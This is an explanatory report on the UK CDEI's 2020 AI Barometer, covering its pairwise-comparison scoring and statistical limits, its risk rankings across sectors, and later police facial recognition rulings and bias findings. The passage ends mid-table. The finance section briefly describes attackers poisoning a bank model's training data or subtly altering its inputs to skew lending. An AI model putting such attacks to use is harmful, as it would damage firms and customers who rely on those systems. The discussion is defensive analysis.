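# The CDEI AI Barometer of June 2020: how it ranked AI risks in five UK sectors

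## What the Barometer was and how its rankings were made

The *AI Barometer Report* (2020) is a study of the risks and opportunities of AI and data use in five UK sectors: criminal justice, financial services, health and social care, digital and social media, and energy and utilities. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), which advised the UK government on data and AI, published it on 18 June 2020. Its main conclusion was that some of the most valuable uses were among the hardest to achieve and were unlikely to happen without coordinated government action. Poor data, uncoordinated policy and a lack of openness about how organisations used AI made these uses harder to achieve, and all three contributed to public distrust.

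Roger Taylor, who chaired the CDEI, wrote in the foreword that its terms of reference were then a little over a year old. They required it to scan for opportunities and risks arising from AI and to identify gaps in the national response. The Barometer was its broad scan, following a first year spent mainly on two narrower reviews, one of online targeting and one of algorithmic bias (unfair treatment of a group that results from an automated system's data, design or use). In a launch post, *An overview of the CDEI's AI Barometer* (2020), the CDEI argued that there was so much commentary on AI, and the evidence behind it was so unclear, that policymakers could not easily tell which issues most needed their attention. The CDEI intended the ranking to help them decide, and also planned to use it to set its own work programme.

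The panels worked before the COVID-19 pandemic. The CDEI added a chapter on what had changed since, and judged that misinformation, the concentration of data in large platforms and digital surveillance had probably become more serious. It did not rerun the surveys, so the scores reflect what experts thought before the first lockdown.

The CDEI chose to work by sector because policymakers and regulators already think in sectors, and because the effect of a technique depends on where people use it. A predictive algorithm that recommends videos, for example, raises different problems from one that diagnoses disease. The CDEI picked these five sectors because they differed in how much personal data they used, how far they had adopted digital technology, whether public or private bodies delivered the services, and how they were regulated. These differences made for useful contrasts, but the five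 sectors are not a representative sample of the whole economy.

### The statements and the judges

CDEI staff first read the policy and research literature, interviewed experts and drew up a list for each sector, typically of about 25 risks and 10 opportunities. There were fewer opportunities because the literature described them in more general terms. The published lists contain 122 risks in total, ranging from 21 in energy to 30 in health. The staff then described each risk in a one- or two-sentence risk statement that panellists could compare with others. Each statement focused on the harmful event and included only a little about its cause and effect, to avoid leading the reader.

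The CDEI merged statements that had a similar cause or remedy. It treated systems that nobody can explain for technical reasons and systems that firms keep secret for commercial reasons as a single risk, since a mandatory standard of explanation might deal with both. Facial recognition, however, had five separate statements on the criminal justice list. This mattered for the rankings because a topic split into five statements has more chances of reaching a top-five list than a topic merged into one, whatever the panel thinks of it. The CDEI called the merging "an imperfect process". It also left out risks that only involved breaking the law, such as deliberate breaches of data protection rules. When the same risk appeared in several sectors, it kept the wording nearly identical and changed only the example.

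For each sector, the CDEI then assembled a panel of around 25 to 30 specialists, inviting people evenly from the public sector, regulators, technology developers, the sector's own industry, academia and civil society. The acknowledgements include Facebook, Google, the Metropolitan Police, Liberty and Big Brother Watch, but don't distinguish panel members from those who helped with the wider research. Some of the people consulted therefore came from organisations whose products or practices were on the list, and others from those organisations' critics. The CDEI hoped that a balanced mix would offset any resulting bias, and said that in later editions it might survey more people and correct for imbalance afterwards.

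The number of experts who took part is not quite clear. The report gives "over 100", while the CDEI's publication page, *AI Barometer 2020* (2020), gives over 120. The respondent numbers printed on the five risk charts add up to 103, so the lower figure may cover survey respondents and the higher one everybody on the panels.

### From choices to scores

Each panellist received two online surveys, one for likelihood and one for impact. Both used pairwise comparison, in which the panellist chose between two risk statements. One criminal justice question asked whether the manipulation of offender risk scores or unclear legal responsibility for decisions made with algorithms was more likely to occur in the next three years. The CDEI defined likelihood as the chance of the event occurring and impact as the degree of harm it would cause. If two risks seemed equally likely, perhaps because both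 were already happening, panellists were to choose the one whose impact would arrive sooner. The CDEI said many of the risks were already under way in some form, so the likelihood scores for those risks partly measure how soon the harm would be felt.

The argument for asking people to compare pairs is that they are better at comparing things than at rating them. Jones and Davies (2023), in *Comparative judgement in education research*, trace the idea to work by Thurstone in 1927 and give the example that people who disagree about how heavy an object is still agree on which of two objects is heavier. Comparing pairs also removes the difference between strict and lenient judges, since nobody can score everything high.

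The CDEI ran the surveys on No More Marking, a website that schools use to assess pupils' writing, and described the site's software only as an open source comparative judgement algorithm. The software almost certainly uses the Bradley–Terry model, which was developed to rank competitors from the results of paired contests. Hamilton and Tawn (2024), in *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement*, describe this model as the typical choice for this kind of assessment. Students following the online course notes *Comparative Judgement Practical* download their decisions from No More Marking and fit the same model to them.

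The model gives every statement a single number, its strength. If statement A has strength a and statement B has strength b, then

P(a panellist chooses A over B) = e^(a − b) / (1 + e^(a − b))

The chance that a judge picks one statement over another depends only on the gap between their strengths. With no gap the chance is 50 per cent, and with a gap of 1 the stronger statement has about a 73 per cent chance. Jones and Davies give the example of two pieces of work with strengths of 1.65 and −0.72, where judges should prefer the first 91 per cent of the time. The panel's choices are known but the strengths are not, so the software starts from each statement's wins and losses and adjusts the strengths until it finds the set that makes the actual choices most probable. This means a statement is not scored lower just because it was compared with strong rivals.

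Strengths of this sort have no natural zero. No More Marking's *How is a scaled score calculated?* explains that the platform sets the average to 0, then stretches and shifts the results to fit the range the user requests. In its worked example the strengths run from −2.8 to 3.2, so putting them on a scale from 0 to 100 means multiplying each by about 16.7 and adding 46.7. The Barometer's relative scores appear to be of this kind, since the CDEI describes 0 as the score of the statements that panellists most consistently placed lowest, and 100 as the score of those they most consistently placed highest. A likelihood score of 0 therefore does not mean that the event described will not happen.

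The CDEI plotted each sector's risks on a chart using their likelihood and impact scores, and divided them into four quadrants. It also made three top-five lists for each sector, ranking risks by likelihood, by impact, and by the two scores multiplied together.

CDEI then took the results to a half-day workshop for each sector, with roughly 20 to 30 people, most of whom had answered the surveys. Participants could challenge the scores, then spent most of the session on three of the risks that had scored high on both. In the health workshop, for example, they discussed at length why the panel had given inaccurate systems a low score. CDEI staff did further research afterwards, and the published quadrants draw on the survey, the workshops and this research.

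### How much data, and how consistent

Over the ten surveys the panellists made more than 4,700 choices, or about 470 per survey. A list of 25 statements contains 300 possible pairs (25 × 24 ÷ 2). Each choice was between two statements, so each statement appeared about 38 times per survey. The CDEI reported around 17 to 20 respondents per sector, or about 25 choices per person in each survey. The charts show between 18 and 22 respondents, and one page gives both 20 and 21 for the same digital and social media results. The mismatch is small and may only reflect people who finished one survey and not the other.

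The Barometer had nearly 19 choices for every item on the list, which is plenty by the standards of the method. Jones and Davies report a common guideline of ten, with suggestions ranging from five to 17. But the choices came from only 20 panellists, so collecting more from the same people would give a firmer estimate of their views and do little to show whether another 20 would agree.

Each survey also received a reliability score between 0 and 1, which measures how consistent the panellists' choices were with one another. The average was 0.77, and the ten surveys ranged from 0.66 to 0.84. The CDEI counted 0.6 as usable, 0.7 as good and 0.8 as excellent. Jones and Davies set a stricter threshold of 0.7 for acceptable reliability, which the lowest-scoring survey did not meet. They also warn that the usual statistic, scale separation reliability, tends to overstate reliability. They prefer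 to split the judges at random into two groups, score the items separately for each group and check how well the two sets of scores agree. They have seen cases where the usual statistic was above 0.7 but the agreement between the two groups was not. On the Barometer's panels, this check would have compared groups of about ten people.

The reliability figure can be turned into a rough margin of error. Scale separation reliability is the share of the variation in scores that is left after subtracting the part due to estimation error:

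reliability = (variance of scores − average squared error) / variance of scores

If the CDEI reported this statistic, as is likely given the platform, an average of 0.77 means that error makes up 23 per cent of the variance. The typical error of a score is then about 0.48 of a standard deviation (the square root of 0.23). If some 25 scores were spread in a bell shape from 0 to 100, their standard deviation would be about 25 points and the typical error about 12 points. Two risks would then have to be around 33 points apart before one could be fairly confident that the panel really ranked one above the other. This estimate rests on an assumed spread, but it suggests reading the rankings in broad bands. A list reliably separates the top risks from the bottom ones, but probably not second place from fourth.

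### What the scores cannot bear

A high reliability score shows that panellists tended to agree, but they could still be wrong, especially if they had all read the same literature. The CDEI said the surveys recorded perceptions of risk, not actual levels of risk. In education, researchers can test such scores against an external measure. Jones and Davies mention a study that compared scores for primary school writing with the pupils' ages. In early 2020 there was no such measure for harms expected over the following three years, so the rankings can only be tested against what happened afterwards.

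Panellists may also have understood the ranking criteria differently. In the workshops, they told the CDEI that "likelihood" and "impact" were harder to apply than they looked. Some had trouble separating likelihood from frequency. The CDEI gave the example of one event that is certain to happen 1 per cent of the time and another that has a 2 per cent chance of happening 50 per cent of the time. On average the two happen equally often, but one panellist could reasonably call the first more likely and another the second. Impact was hard to judge because harms to a person, a company and society have no common unit. If half a panel had individuals in mind and the other half institutions, the model would still place every risk on one scale, and the result might match neither group's view. Panellists suggested that a future survey should check whether each person's choices were consistent, so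 that somebody who put A above B and B above C also put A above C.

Comparisons between sectors need particular care because each panel judged its own list of risks, and the scores were scaled to fit that list. In an invented example, a risk has a strength of 1 in two sectors. It scores 67 out of 100 in the first, where the other risks run from −1 to 2, and 100 in the second, where they run from −3 to 1, although its strength is the same in both. The CDEI stated that a score shows how a risk stood against the others on its sector's list, but it had also standardised the wording of common risks in order to compare them across sectors. In the health chapter, it wrote that risks of underuse "typically scored higher than similar risks in other sectors". That can only mean that they stood higher on the health list than on the other lists. It does not show that the health panel thought them more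 serious in absolute terms than the energy panel did.

Researchers can link separate scales by anchoring, which means including items with known scores from one exercise in the next. Jones and Davies regard this as a particular strength of comparative judgement. Nearly identical wording is not enough to link two scales, since algorithmic bias in sentencing and algorithmic bias in insurance may differ in seriousness. The Barometer's sector scales cannot be linked because nobody compared risks from different sectors directly.

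The combined top-five lists have their own flaw. They multiply likelihood and harm scores, which makes sense in conventional risk assessment because a probability of zero means no expected harm. In the Barometer, a zero means only that a risk ranked last, so the least likely risk on a list gets a combined score of 0 even if the panel thought it the most harmful. Changing where the scale's zero sits can also reverse the order of two risks. The illustrative numbers below do not come from the Barometer.

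| | Likelihood × impact | Same scores with 50 added to each |
|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 20 × 90 = 1,800 | 70 × 140 = 9,800 |
| Risk B | 45 × 45 = 2,025 | 95 × 95 = 9,025 |

Adding 50 to every score doesn't change the gaps between them, so the model predicts the same choices by the panel. Yet B leads in the first column and A in the second. When the lowest score is set to zero, multiplication ranks risks that score fairly high on both likelihood and impact above those that are extreme on one, so unlikely catastrophes tend to drop out. The choice of zero doesn't affect the separate lists for likelihood and impact, or the quadrants if their dividing lines move with the scores. The CDEI used the high-likelihood, high-impact quadrant to focus the workshops. It presented the survey throughout as a starting point for discussion, and rough bands are good enough for that.

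### The opportunity vote

The opportunity ratings are less reliable than the risk scores. Panellists rated each opportunity in a live vote at the workshops, judging the size of its benefit and the difficulty of achieving it. They had just been invited to amend and add to the list, and the CDEI admitted that there was too little time to make sure everybody understood what each new entry covered. The vote also used an absolute scale, so panellists did not have to choose between two attractive options.

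Opinions varied widely, and many averages ended up near the middle. Such averages are hard to interpret because, on a ten-point scale, a panel split evenly between 2 and 8 has the same mean as one in which everybody votes 5. The CDEI published a chart of the spread for the energy sector, which shows, for example, closer agreement on more efficient energy use than on combining data from different sectors. The CDEI thought pairwise comparison would probably have been better here too, but struggled to find a platform that worked live and produced reliability statistics.

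The published opportunity charts also differ from the votes. The criminal justice panel voted on 14 opportunities, but the final chart has 11. The energy panel also voted on 14, and its chart has 10. The CDEI based these charts on panel discussion and further research as well as the vote, which was sensible given how the vote had gone. But the Barometer's main conclusion, that some of the largest benefits are among the hardest to achieve, rests on the opportunities part of the exercise, which has no reliability score.

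## Criminal justice and financial services: automated judgements about individuals

Police forces, prisons, banks and insurers use data to make decisions about individuals, such as whom to stop in the street, which prisoners may join a rehabilitation course, and who gets a loan and at what price. The expert panels for criminal justice and financial services both ranked biased algorithms among their top risks. Apart from bias, the criminal justice panel was most concerned about facial recognition, and the finance panel about cyberattacks, regulators' limited capacity and the companies that hold the most data.

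### What the criminal justice panel ranked

The criminal justice list contained 26 risks from policing, the courts, prisons and probation, and 22 panellists answered the survey. The CDEI published three top-five lists.

| Rank | Most likely | Highest impact | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Excessive data retention by facial recognition systems | Entrenchment of over-policing | Loss of privacy in public through facial recognition |
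| 2 | Lack of awareness and agreement on police facial recognition | Insufficient human oversight of algorithms | Lack of explainability |
| 3 | Low digital maturity | Algorithmic bias | Algorithmic bias |
| 4 | Loss of privacy in public through facial recognition | Higher-impact cyberattacks | Lack of awareness and agreement on police facial recognition |
| 5 | Lack of explainability | Loss of confidence in public institutions | Excessive data retention by facial recognition systems |

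The first two columns have no risk in common, and four of the five entries in the combined column come from the likelihood column. Over-policing, which the panel thought the most harmful risk, is not in the combined column. It occurs when an algorithm trained on past police records sends officers back to communities that police have already targeted unfairly. The panel considered it relatively unlikely within three years, perhaps because many of the UK forces that had tried predictive crime mapping had since stopped or switched to tools of their own.

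Ten risks fell into the CDEI's quadrant for higher likelihood and higher impact. Five of them concerned police facial recognition: loss of privacy in public, excessive data retention, bias, inaccuracy and the lack of public agreement. The rest were unclear rules on sharing data with private firms, demands for victims' phone data, biased decision-making tools, decisions that nobody can explain, and people not knowing that an algorithm had played a part. All five facial recognition statements scored high, compared with five of the other 21, so the CDEI's splitting of the topic into five does not fully explain the panel's concern. But the five ratings are not really independent, since a panellist who distrusted the technology in general would probably have rated all of them highly.

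The same technology was one of the sector's main opportunities, because it could help police find known suspects without many extra officers. The CDEI classed this as harder to achieve, along with better prediction of reoffending and fairer court decisions. The easier gains were deploying officers more effectively, automating office work and sparing staff from viewing traumatic images. Panellists worried that new AI tools would attract money that could do more good elsewhere, for example in digitising court records, which AI systems would need anyway.

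### Why facial recognition worried the panel

Facial recognition software scores how alike two faces are. In live use, cameras scan passers-by and the software compares each face with a watch list of people the police want to find. If a score passes a threshold, the system alerts an officer, who decides whether to stop the person. In retrospective use, police start with a picture of a suspect, perhaps from CCTV, and search stored photographs for similar faces. With a lower threshold, the software finds more of the people the police are looking for, but also flags more of the wrong people.

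Some panellists objected that nobody outside the police could tell how people got onto watch lists. The lists might include people arrested but never charged, or people wanted for minor offences. Forces did not always fully answer freedom of information requests about their policies, and their record on storing images was poor. Some had allegedly continued to keep custody photographs of people released without charge after the High Court ruled the practice unlawful in 2012. In 2019 the Metropolitan Police shared facial images with a property developer in King's Cross.

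The panel was also unhappy with police trials of facial recognition. Medical trials follow established protocols, but police had no agreed way to evaluate the technology, no criteria for moving to full use, and no clear distinction between a trial and an ordinary operation. The systems had no widely recognised certification, and some suppliers did not allow outsiders to test their software for bias by ethnicity or gender. The CDEI found few robust evaluations of how the systems performed on the street, so the panel had limited evidence for its bias and inaccuracy scores.

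### The Bridges case and what followed

The CDEI based its account of the law on a 2019 High Court ruling that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition lawfully, within a "clear and sufficient" legal framework. It added that other deployments might not be lawful, and that the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, wanted a binding code of practice. *R (Bridges) v The Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), a Court of Appeal judgment given less than eight weeks after the Barometer came out, overturned much of the High Court's ruling.

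Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner supported by the organisation Liberty, had twice been near the force's cameras in Cardiff. South Wales Police had used the system about 50 times and may have scanned 500,000 faces, against watch lists of 400 to 800 people. Bridges won on three of five grounds:

- Officers had no clear guidance on where they could use the system or whom they could put on a watch list. This left them too much discretion to meet the legal standard for interfering with private life.
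- The force had written its data protection impact assessment on the basis that the system did not infringe the right to private life.
- It had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex, as its equality duty required.

He lost on proportionality because the judges considered the potential benefits great and the effect on him minor. They also dismissed a ground about a policy document. They noted no clear evidence that the software was biased, but the force had failed on equality by not checking whether it was.

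The panel had raised the same problems with watch lists and locations, which supports its view that the technology lacked proper rules. This is less impressive as a forecast because Bridges's case was already public and Liberty appears in the Barometer's acknowledgements.

The Metropolitan Police adopted a revised policy in September 2024, and two High Court judges upheld it on 21 April 2026 in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (2026). The policy allows officers to use live facial recognition only at crime or missing-person hotspots, in protective security operations such as major events, or where intelligence suggests a wanted person will be present. It also sets criteria for watch lists and requires senior authorisation and a proportionality assessment for each use. The judges decided that these rules dealt with the faults found in *Bridges*.

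One of the claimants, Shaun Thompson, had experienced the kind of mistake the Barometer's panel feared. In February 2024 the system matched him to a picture of his brother, who was on a watch list. Police stopped and questioned him near London Bridge, and threatened him with arrest when he refused to give fingerprints. But he and his fellow claimant, Silkie Carlo of Big Brother Watch, argued only that the policy left officers too much discretion. They did not challenge its proportionality or bring a claim under the equality duty. *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* (Page, 2026) observes that this narrow framing left significant questions unanswered. *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition* (Starkey, 2026) reported on the day of the ruling that an appeal would follow.

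### New evidence of bias

The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, has since tested police systems for bias and found very different results for live and retrospective use. According to MCTD, a Cambridge research centre on technology and democracy, the Metropolitan Police's live system made very few false matches at a threshold of 0.6 or above, and the differences by race, age and gender at those settings were not statistically significant. With so few errors to compare, however, a test could miss a modest difference between groups.

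The results were much worse for the software that police use to search the Police National Database, which holds more than 19 million custody photographs. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Facial Recognition Bias Claims* gives the false positive rates.

| Person in the picture | False positive rate |
|---|---|
| White | 0.04% |
| Asian | 4% |
| Black | 5.5% |
| Black men | 0.4% |
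| Black women | 9.9% |

The error rate for Black people was more than 100 times that for white people, and most of the gap came from errors involving women. The laboratory found this bias only "in a limited set of circumstances", so the figures do not describe every search, but police run an estimated 25,000 searches a month.

The bias had been known about for more than a year, according to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. Police forces had successfully argued against a measure that addressed it, complaining that a more accurate version of the system produced fewer potential suspects. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney said the regulator had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office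 and police. The panel was therefore right to rank bias high, but it had mostly discussed live cameras, and the clearest evidence came from database searches.

### More cameras, and a law still to come

Police use of live facial recognition has grown faster than the law. From October 2025 to March 2026, the Metropolitan Police ran a pilot in Croydon with cameras fixed to lampposts and other street furniture. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that more than 470,000 people passed the cameras and police made 173 arrests. That is about one arrest for every 2,700 people. The force planned to put similar cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026.

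In the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), ministers also cited a 10.5 per cent fall in crime in the pilot area compared with the previous year. That comparison cannot separate the effect of the cameras from the effects of anything else that changed in Croydon. Comparing the pilot area with a similar area without cameras would have helped, and the Barometer's panel had asked for this sort of trial design.

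On 4 November 2026 the government promised a specific law on police facial recognition, independent testing for bias, a statutory code of practice and a watchdog that could seek a court injunction against forces that break the rules. This followed a consultation from December 2025 to February 2026. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) extends the plans to other public bodies and similar technologies.

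William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, oversees police use of biometrics. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he welcomed the plans but asked how the law would measure necessity and proportionality, and whether the watchdog would have enough money. He had also seen forces use live facial recognition in different ways, which the panel had complained about six years earlier. When he issued the statement on 17 November, the government had not yet put the Police Reform Bill before Parliament.

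### Reoffending scores and victims' phones

Prisons and probation services use scores to estimate how likely somebody is to reoffend. These scores rely heavily on criminal records, which reflect police decisions as well as people's behaviour. If police search one group more often, they will detect more of its offences, and members of that group may get higher scores than others who behaved in the same way. The CDEI gave the example of some prisons that use a score to decide who is eligible for rehabilitation courses, because research suggests that the benefit depends on an offender's level of risk. Staff can use their judgement in marginal cases, but prisoners well below the threshold cannot take part.

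The panel's example of good practice was OASys, a system introduced in 2001 to assess offenders' risks and needs and help plan their sentences. It combines calculated scores with structured professional judgement and does not use machine learning. Several evaluations found that the scores predicted outcomes better than professional judgement alone. This is a good reason to use them, but it does not show that they are fair. If evaluators measure reoffending from police and court records, the same bias can affect both the prediction and the outcome they check it against.

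Human review also has limits. In focus groups with Hampshire Police, officers were more sceptical of algorithms than expected. Other officials may follow a score because they fear criticism for ignoring it, or do not realise they are allowed to reject it.

The panel's third major theme was the amount of phone data that investigators demand, especially from people who report sexual offences. Refusing to hand over a phone did not automatically end a case, but the case would not proceed if police or prosecutors thought the refusal blocked a reasonable line of inquiry. Victims might therefore have to choose between their privacy and a prosecution. The software used to extract the data made this worse because it typically copied everything on the phone, including other people's messages, and sometimes delivered the contents as one large PDF for an investigator to search.

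Inspectors of the Crown Prosecution Service found that requests for victims' data were disproportionate in 39 per cent of cases, and that forensic examination of phones could take 11 months. Police and prosecutors had both issued guidance in April 2019, but the CDEI noted that practice did not always follow it. Panellists saw little evidence that more data led to better verdicts, which makes it hard to say how much intrusion is proportionate.

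### What the finance panel ranked

The finance list had 23 risks, and 18 panellists answered the survey. Nine risks fell into the quadrant for higher likelihood and higher impact.

| Rank | Most likely | Highest impact | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Data monopolies | Regulator resourcing | Algorithmic bias |
| 2 | Algorithmic bias | Algorithmic bias | Higher-impact cyberattacks |
| 3 | Consumer disempowerment | Higher-impact cyberattacks | Lack of explainability |
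| 4 | Higher-impact cyberattacks | New interdependencies and systemic risks | Data monopolies |
| 5 | Lack of explainability | Lack of explainability | Consumer disempowerment |

In financial services, bias, cyberattacks and poor explainability made the top five for both likelihood and impact, and they also lead the combined list. Their position therefore depends less on the CDEI multiplying the scores than the order of the criminal justice list does. Consumer disempowerment means that firms learn enough from customer data to work out, for example, who would pay a higher price.

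The panel expected firms to need no help developing profitable uses, such as new banking apps and loans for people lenders had previously turned away. It thought support for vulnerable customers and better regulatory compliance might need government incentives, because they cost money and bring little immediate profit. Detecting fraud and money laundering was also among the opportunities that were harder to achieve. By one estimate, 95 per cent of laundered money went undetected. Banks mostly used AI to reduce false alarms about single transactions, but large laundering networks spread their money over many accounts, so finding them would require looking for wider patterns.

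### Proxy variables and fair prices

Removing ethnicity from a lender's data does not stop its software from discriminating by ethnicity. Suppose a bank has lent less often to people from one ethnic group, many of whom live in the same few areas. Software trained on the bank's past decisions can learn that applicants from those postcodes are less likely to get a loan, and keep rejecting them. The postcode is then a proxy variable, meaning data that stands in for the ethnicity the bank removed. Income or a combination of other details can have the same effect. The CDEI also described this problem in criminal justice tools.

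Using postcodes to assess borrowers can also be unfair for reasons unrelated to ethnicity. Residents of a former mining town may look like risky borrowers because of an economic collapse years ago, even if the location no longer predicts who will repay. Lenders also have too little data to accurately assess people who rarely use digital services.

Fairness is harder to judge in insurance, because insurers have to distinguish between customers to set prices. Car insurers may charge different premiums by age but not by sex, although average risk differs with both. Better prediction will produce more cases like these. In an invented example, 90 customers each cost an insurer £100 a year and ten each cost £1,100. If the insurer cannot tell them apart, it must charge everybody £200 to cover its costs. If it can, 90 people pay £100 less and the other ten pay £900 more, which some may not be able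 to afford. The predictions are accurate and the insurer has not used a protected characteristic, so testing for bias would not settle whether the new prices are fair.

Panellists complained that firms were being left to answer such questions themselves. Many of them worked for financial firms, and they argued that it was neither reasonable nor desirable for companies to decide what is just. Clear rules would also protect firms from later claims that they had acted unfairly. The panel wanted regulators to say which types of personal data firms could legitimately use to calculate risk, or to make firms show that their use of unconventional data would not leave customers worse off.

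### Explaining decisions to regulators

The finance panel rated poor explainability as a much greater risk than poor transparency. Poor explainability meant that supervisory bodies could not examine how a system worked, while poor transparency meant that consumers could not challenge decisions because they did not know about or understand the algorithms involved. The panel thought both were likely but considered poor transparency less harmful. The CDEI suggested that panellists trusted regulators more than consumers to keep firms in check. Many customers cannot make an informed choice even when a firm tells them everything, and markets built on the assumption that they can will disadvantage vulnerable or less engaged customers.

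This result is hard to apply to other sectors. The explainability statement on the criminal justice list was about people affected by a decision, not regulators, so the two panels were judging different harms under the same name.

The panel ranked regulators' lack of resources and expertise as the most harmful risk of all, which also weakens the case for relying on them. Regulators were already dealing with cryptocurrencies, cybersecurity and the move to cloud services. The Bank of England had surveyed firms' use of machine learning in 2019, and in January 2020 it and the Financial Conduct Authority announced a forum with industry to study AI in financial markets.

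### Cyberattacks and concentrated data

AI gives attackers new ways to interfere with a bank. They can poison a model's training data or change its inputs too slightly for anyone to notice. Each altered loan decision may look normal, but thousands of them could leave the bank with much riskier lending than it intended and too little capital to cover it. Explainability also matters because if staff cannot quickly tell whether somebody has tampered with a system, they may have to take it offline even when no attack has happened. The CDEI found little published data on cyberattacks, so the panel had no firm figures on their frequency.

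Many financial firms depended on the same few cloud providers, so a single failure could affect a large part of the sector. Customer data was also concentrated in a few large institutions, and panellists feared that big technology companies would enter the market with even more data. Established banks did not always benefit from their data, since much of it was in old systems that were expensive to update.

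The main remedy in place was open banking, introduced in January 2018, which lets customers share their account data with competing providers. Barclays, for example, used it to show customers up to eight accounts from other banks in its own app. Use was rising by late 2019, though few consumers had heard of the scheme. The Financial Conduct Authority was considering whether to extend it to other financial products. The panel doubted that measures within one sector would be enough, because the companies with the most data often worked across several industries and countries.

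## Health, social media and energy: misinformation, platform power and unused data

The finance panel worried that a few large institutions held most of their sector's data. The digital and social media panel had a similar concern about the largest online platforms and ranked their market power second on its combined list. The health and energy panels also worried that care providers, public bodies and energy firms often failed to collect or share data that could have helped people.

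### What the health panel ranked

The health and social care list was the longest, with 30 risks, and 21 panellists answered the survey.

| Rank | Most likely | Highest impact | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Worsened health inequalities due to lack of data | Higher-impact cyberattacks | Higher-impact cyberattacks |
| 2 | Lack of transparency in algorithmic decisions | Loss of trust in institutions | Algorithmic bias |
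| 3 | Low e-health literacy | Worsened health inequalities due to unequal access | Worsened health inequalities due to lack of data |
| 4 | Algorithmic bias | Poor medical advice | Poor medical advice |
| 5 | Professional distrust | Algorithmic bias | Low e-health literacy |

Low e-health literacy means people cannot tell whether medical information online is reliable. Professional distrust means doctors and care workers doubt useful tools and so ignore them.

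The CDEI rated ten of the 30 risks as both higher likelihood and higher impact. It rated 25 of the 30 as higher likelihood, so likelihood did little to separate them. The CDEI also did not choose which risks to discuss in depth by score alone. The chapter's three themes were misinformation, algorithmic bias and underuse in social care, although cyberattacks topped the combined list and underuse in social care was rated lower impact.

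Many privacy risks scored lower for impact than they did in other sectors. The CDEI thought this reflected the benefits patients get from sharing their data. That is plausible, but the scores are relative, so privacy risks may have scored lower because they were compared with more serious risks such as misdiagnosis. The exception, which the panel scored high for impact, was consent for new kinds of health data, such as data from wearable devices, medical apps and online genetic tests. Such data could affect whether somebody gets health insurance.

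The CDEI judged 12 of the 13 opportunities in health to be higher benefit. Hospitals and care providers run on tight budgets, so even software that keeps track of equipment can help. Patient apps, drug research and automated paperwork were judged easier to achieve than better diagnosis, earlier detection of epidemics and smaller health inequalities. Panellists disagreed about whether automation would reduce the number of staff the NHS needed.

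### Misleading medical advice

The statement on poor medical advice covered false claims on social media and in search results, as well as apps that misdiagnose users. Developers of these apps have a reason to be too cautious, because they could be liable if an app tells a sick person that nothing is wrong. In a hypothetical example, 10,000 people use a symptom checker and 100 of them have the illness. If the app catches all 100 but also flags one in ten of the others, it sends 1,090 people to a doctor, of whom 990 are well. The health service, not the developer, pays for the appointments.

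An app that gives medical advice counts in law as a medical device, even if its developer denies this in the small print. Panellists doubted that regulators could enforce the rule across so many apps, and app stores had no duty to check the apps' advice. Wellbeing apps fell outside the rules, and consumers often did not know the difference between these and medical apps.

The pandemic tested this part of the ranking almost at once. In March 2020, up to half of the news that people read on Facebook was about COVID-19, and false claims about prevention and cures spread from the start. Platforms that had been reluctant to remove misleading posts began removing them much faster, and Facebook and Instagram directed users to the NHS and the World Health Organisation. Several platforms relied more on automated moderation because fewer moderators were available, and Facebook admitted that this might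 remove some legitimate posts. The panel had been right to take the risk seriously, though earlier campaigns against vaccination had already given it good reason to.

### Bias when ethnicity matters to the diagnosis

Some conditions look different in different ethnic groups, so a doctor may need to know a patient's ethnicity. Removing ethnicity from a diagnostic system's data could therefore make the system worse for the patients the removal was meant to protect. A lender, by contrast, has no good reason to use an applicant's ethnicity, and the difficulty in lending is that other variables can act as proxies for it.

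These systems also need training data from people like the patients they will serve. The CDEI gave the example of radiology software that was trialled in the West Midlands but had been trained mainly on Hungarian patients. If a disease is rarer or looks different in a group that hardly appears in the training data, the software has little chance to learn to recognise it in that group. The CDEI reported no error rates from the trial, so the example doesn't show that the software failed, but it does show why hospitals should test such software on their own patients. The CDEI contrasted the trial with DeepMind's work at Moorfields Eye Hospital, which used data from a large and diverse group of UK patients to train a system that detects eye disease.

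Hospitals cannot always run this kind of check. Some do not record ethnicity when they scan a patient, and developers had no duty to publish the size or make-up of their training data. Some panellists proposed a short standard statement describing the people whose data a developer had used, so that a hospital's buyers could quickly compare those people with the hospital's own patients. Even then, there is no perfect standard against which to measure bias, because doctors disagree about diagnoses and the same doctor may judge differently at different times of day.

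All this makes the panel's low ranking of inaccurate systems more surprising. The CDEI placed them in the box for lower likelihood and higher impact, so the panel expected them to be uncommon but seriously harmful. Medical devices need certification before sale, which may have reassured the panel. The wording of the list may also have affected the ranking. Software that works well on average but misreads scans from one ethnic group is both inaccurate and biased, so a panellist worried about it could have chosen the statement on bias.

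### Missing data in social care

Social care, which includes care homes and help for people in their own homes, was far behind healthcare in its use of data. The CDEI described a UK market of tens of thousands of providers, many with low profits and little obligation to record more than regulators required. No public body was responsible for gathering data to improve the whole system. Planners therefore struggled to estimate demand, compare costs or predict which providers might fail.

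Because there was so little data on social care, few people could imagine what AI might do there, so there was little incentive to collect more. Most existing tools served individuals. For example, care home staff can use acoustic monitoring to check whether a resident is awake at night. The CDEI expected the lack of data to cause more trouble as hospitals, GPs and social care services began to plan together.

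Future Care Capital responded to the Barometer by calling for government intervention to improve social care data, warning that poor data could leave adults and children without adequate protection. This is not independent support for the finding, because the organisation had given the CDEI expert input on the health chapter and the Barometer had cited its earlier proposal for a legal duty on public bodies to collect and share such data.

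### What the social media panel ranked

The digital and social media list had 22 risks.

| Rank | Most likely | Highest impact | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Market power of platforms | Political micro-targeting | Political micro-targeting |
| 2 | Regulator resourcing | Behavioural manipulation | Market power of platforms |
| 3 | Political micro-targeting | Misinformation and disinformation | Misinformation and disinformation |
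| 4 | Transparency of data use | Cyberattacks | Behavioural manipulation |
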